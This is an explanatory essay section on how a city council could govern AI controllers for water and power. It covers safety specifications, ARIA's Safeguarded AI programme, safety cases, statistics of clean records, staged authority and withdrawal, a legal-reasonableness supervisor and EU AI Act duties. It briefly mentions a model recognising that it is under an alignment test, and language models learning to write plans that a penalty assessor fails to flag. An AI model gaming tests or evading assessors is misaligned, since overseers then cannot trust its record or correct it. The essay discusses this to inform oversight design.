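One objection is that a safety specification depends on values that people disagree about. To prove that a power rota is fair, someone has to define fairness, and Harbour and Hill would define it differently. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say that "harm" is vague, with disputed edge cases, and that neither a measurable proxy for it nor a specification learned from human behaviour reliably avoids the problem.

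One of their replies is that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help a council that has to approve a rota. A better reply is that an incomplete specification can still be useful. Their most ambitious level of specification would encode everything humans might want in every context, but engineers already write specifications for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region.

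A specification also has to be something a system can satisfy completely. A controller required to keep every home above a minimum pressure fully satisfies that rule once they all are, although it may still have a separate target to pursue within the rule. An instruction to maximise average speed has no such stopping point, because a higher average always counts as an improvement.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Suppose one councillor wants every district to spend the same number of hours without power, and another wants fewer hours where many frail people live. Software could search past evenings for one on which the two rules would have produced very different rotas. The council could then discuss that evening rather than fairness in the abstract. It would still have to choose between the rules, and Dalrymple and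 colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks a society accepts.

The objection therefore rules out proving that a system serves residents' interests in general, unless residents first agree on what those interests are. It is much weaker against proofs about minimum pressure or the longest permitted power cut, because residents may disagree about the exact limit but mostly agree that there should be one.

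The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has been trying to make the approach practical. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave the programme's budget as £59 million in 2025 and announced funding for six teams to study how specifications could reflect social values.

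The plan has changed a lot since then. ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the programme's machine learning because it expected many of the necessary abilities to be developed without its help. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, programme director Ammann says that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The original programme also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and puts more emphasis on making society resilient.

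The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. As a precedent, Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. A city could use similar methods to protect its checker from tampering. ARIA lists grid management, traffic signals and water operations as possible applications, but a council shouldn't plan on having a verified city controller by 2027. Ammann still lists whose preferences a specification should reflect as one of the programme's open challenges.

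### A safety case for the water controller

Before any system goes live, the council could ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. "The city's AI is safe" is too vague to support with evidence. A usable claim for the water controller might be:

*For the next 12 months, version 1 can set the night-time pressure in one main in Centre with less than a one-in-10,000 chance per night of leaving any home without water for over an hour.*

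That claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checker never passes a setting below 3.2 bar | A proof about its code; trials with deliberately bad commands | Someone changes the code later |
| 3.2 bar is enough for every home | Measurements on top floors | Nobody has measured older buildings with narrow pipes |
| The checker detects faulty pressure readings | Calibration records; trials with disconnected sensors | A sensor that drifts slowly looks normal |
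| The ordinary schedule is a safe fallback | Years of service records | The records include no long power cut |
| An engineer can take over within 20 minutes | Unannounced drills at night | Trained staff leave |

The argument needs all five. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each sub-claim except the one about 3.2 bar being enough, where their confidence is only 60% because of the older buildings. If the doubts are independent, their confidence that all five hold is

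0.95⁴ × 0.6 = 49%.

A better proof of the checker's code might raise confidence in that sub-claim from 95% to 99.9%, but the total would only reach 51%. Measuring the pressure in some of the older buildings might raise the 60% to 80%, which would bring the total to 65%. The percentages are only judgements, but they give the council a reason to measure the pressure before paying for a better proof.

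A language model agent's safety case would have a different weakest point. If it relied on an alignment test, the council would have to consider whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. The city could avoid relying on the test result by giving the agent no way to send commands to the pumps.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the developers of a sufficiently risky system should have to demonstrate that it is safe. The developer knows the system best but also wants the sale, so the council should pay a separate team to look for flaws in the developer's safety argument. Both teams need evidence that suppliers may be reluctant to share. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) reports that San José had trouble getting some vendors to disclose their training data and accuracy figures. In November 2023 the city founded the GovAI Coalition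 so that it and other public agencies with the same problem could set a common standard. A city acting alone can still require access to evidence in its contract, before it pays.

### How little a clean record proves

A supplier may offer a long run without accidents as its main evidence. Suppose a system has run for n days without a disaster, and each day carried the same independent chance p of one. The probability of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

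(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean days, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% a day, which would mean three or four disasters a year. To show that disasters happen on fewer than one day in 10,000, the city would need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. If one disaster happened during the trial, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 days.

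The calculation also holds only if nothing changes. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version has a record of about 90 days, so the upper bound never falls below 3.3% a day. Engineers may be able to show that a small update leaves the old evidence valid, but they should be reluctant to assume this for a more capable model, because some of the simulated traffic and epidemic controllers changed their behaviour suddenly as they grew.

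A past safety record can also become less reliable because people change their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. Other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, so the record would not show that the failure rate will be below one per million miles. Even if drivers did not change, 95% confidence in that rate would require three million miles without a failure. In the example city, residents who had come to rely on the water supply might stop keeping bottled water, so the same outage would do more harm.

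Pooling records from many cities would help. A hundred cities running the same version would accumulate 30,000 days of records in ten months. But the cities would have different pipes and residents, and a shared flaw could affect all of them during the same heatwave.

Engineers can also avoid the 82-year wait by building the system so that a disaster requires several failures at once. Suppose the controller must issue a dangerous command and the checker must miss it. If the controller issues a dangerous command on one day in 100 and the checker misses one dangerous command in 100, a disaster happens on one day in 10,000. About 300 clean trials would be enough to support each figure, and engineers could test the checker in an afternoon by feeding it dangerous commands.

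The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that also causes the checker to miss them, the rate rises to about one day in 900. The city should therefore give the checker its own sensors.

The council can set the length of a trial by comparing the record with what is at stake. Suppose the controller saves water worth €2,000 a day. A cautious council might let it operate once

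(3/n) × cost of the worst mistake < daily benefit.

If the worst mistake would cost €10 million, the city needs about 15,000 clean days, or 41 years. If the checker and the restriction to one main keep the damage below €100,000, 150 days are enough. Enforced limits can therefore make an otherwise impossible trial practical. The formula works for burst pipes and leaks but not for every decision. It doesn't account for who bears the loss, and few people would accept a price on the life of someone who uses a ventilator at home. The council should enforce an exemption from the power cuts for that household, whatever the system's record.

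### Granting authority in stages

The council can begin with little authority and extend it as evidence comes in. For the water controller, the stages might be:

| Stage | What happens | What the council should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The controller recommends a pressure and an engineer sets it | When engineers disagree with it, and who turns out to be right |
| Parallel running | The software records the controller's commands but never sends them | How it would act in every season and in rehearsed emergencies |
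| Limited operation | The controller sets the pressure in one main at night, behind the checker | How residents fare, and how often the checker steps in |
| Review | Independent reviewers compare the results with the safety case | Whether to extend, keep or reduce its authority |
| Withdrawal | The ordinary schedule takes over | What went wrong, and what a new safety case must include |

Each stage can give misleading results. Engineers who receive good advice for months may stop checking it, so the city could occasionally insert a bad recommendation and see whether they notice. Parallel running tests the controller's decisions but not their effects, because nobody on a top floor has yet turned on a tap at the lower pressure. The results of limited operation depend on where the trial takes place, and a trial in Harbour might look smooth only because people there have given up complaining.

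Some systems never need to go beyond advice. Virginia ran a pilot in which agentic AI searched state regulations and guidance for redundant or burdensome language, which doesn't require the power to repeal rules. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) relays the state's claims that the initiative found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings and helped cut the time for processing permits and licences by almost 80%. The software was only one part of that initiative.

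In August 2026 the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local agencies. It sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. It has separate guides for agents that work inside an agency and agents that face the public. It also distinguishes types of change to a system and sets out a review path. A city could use the same approach to decide when to restart the count of clean days. Correcting the spelling in an alert would need no new trial. Changing the pressure limits would need a new review of the safety case, and replacing the model would send the controller back to parallel running.

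PYMNTS summarises the playbook's main argument as saying that governments need governance structures in place before they build agents into public services. Many have gone ahead without them. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* reports on a survey of 100 technology decision-makers in US federal agencies, 45% of whom said their organisation already used agentic AI in at least one workflow. Although 94% said they were prepared on security and oversight, only 35% had defined rules for human review or for referring problems upwards, and only 34% had clarified who had authority over decisions and who was accountable for them. The sample is small and federal agencies aren't cities, but the gap between feeling prepared and having defined rules is large.

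Withdrawing authority needs the most preparation, because the city is likely to do it when other things are going wrong. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, fewer than a third of federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down. The example city should write down in advance what triggers withdrawal, such as a home losing water or the checker replacing more than 5% of commands in a week. It should also name the engineer who can withdraw authority without asking permission and decide how residents can force a rollback. Every few months, staff should run the pumps without the controller for a night to check that they still can, because if they can't, the controller has more authority than the council voted to give it.

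### A supervisor based on legal reasonableness

Fixed limits can't cover every way of treating people badly. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a supervisory layer that would check a city system's plans against the legal standard of the "reasonable person". English courts have used this standard since the nineteenth century to decide whether someone was negligent.

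Mushkani traces one version to the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In Hand's formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a backup pump costs €50,000 and would prevent a 2% chance of €4 million in damage, the expected loss is €80,000, so it would be unreasonable to go without the pump.

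Mushkani's Urban Reasonableness Layer would have four stages:

1. It turns requests and sensor data into a structured description of what the system intends to do.
2. It finds the relevant bylaws, legal precedents and standards that residents have agreed on.
3. An assessor compares the plan with them and issues a penalty if the plan departs from what is reasonable.
4. The penalty feeds back into the system's reward, so that later plans change.

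For example, if a flood-response agent proposed sending traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the layer would flag the unequal burden and request changes until the plan met measures of equity. Residents would set the thresholds over several months of public deliberation. Mushkani recommends starting with one service, such as traffic routing, at a low tier of autonomy. From lowest to highest, the four tiers are a tool that supplies measurements, an assistant that proposes options, an associate that handles routine tasks, and a pioneer that explores new policies.

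The standard's main attraction is that a lawyer or resident can call a plan unreasonable even though nobody foresaw it, whereas the pressure checker only applies its three rules. But courts apply the standard after the event, with time to hear both sides, while an assessor has to apply it in minutes with nobody from the affected neighbourhood there to argue. Mushkani presents the layer as a conceptual framework, so a council can't yet look up how often an assessor would be right.

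The fourth stage could also backfire. A system trained to avoid the assessor's penalties may learn to write plans that the assessor fails to flag, as language models did when researchers penalised only the reward hacks they could detect. The city could instead keep the assessor's judgements out of training and have the assessor send doubtful plans to a person. The fixed limits would still block the most dangerous commands.

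### What European law would require

If the example city were in the European Union, the law would require some of these precautions. The AI Act classifies safety components in the city's roads, water and power supply as high-risk, and its preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A controller that only shortens traffic queues might not count as high-risk if its failure could not endanger anyone.

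The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and test for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The city, as the deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city finds that the system may be dangerous, it has to suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

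These duties resemble parts of a safety case, but there is a large gap because the provider assesses its own compliance for critical infrastructure, and the Act doesn't require an outside check. The Act does require a new assessment after a substantial modification, so a major update can restart both the legal process and the count of clean days.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The December date applies to critical infrastructure. A city that buys a controller before then can still write the same duties into its contract.

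Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, before they use many kinds of high-risk AI, to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The article exempts critical infrastructure, so the example city would not have to make this assessment for a safety component that rations power between Harbour and Hill, even though the choice could endanger people who depend on electricity.

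The exemption depends on how the software is used. If the same software also decided who qualified for essential public benefits or services, that use would fall into another high-risk category, and the city would have to carry out the assessment for it. Deciding whether to spare a household from power cuts because of a home ventilator might count as such a use, depending on how the city had set up the scheme. The council could avoid the legal argument by voluntarily assessing the whole system and publishing the assessment before the vote on whether to let the controller operate.
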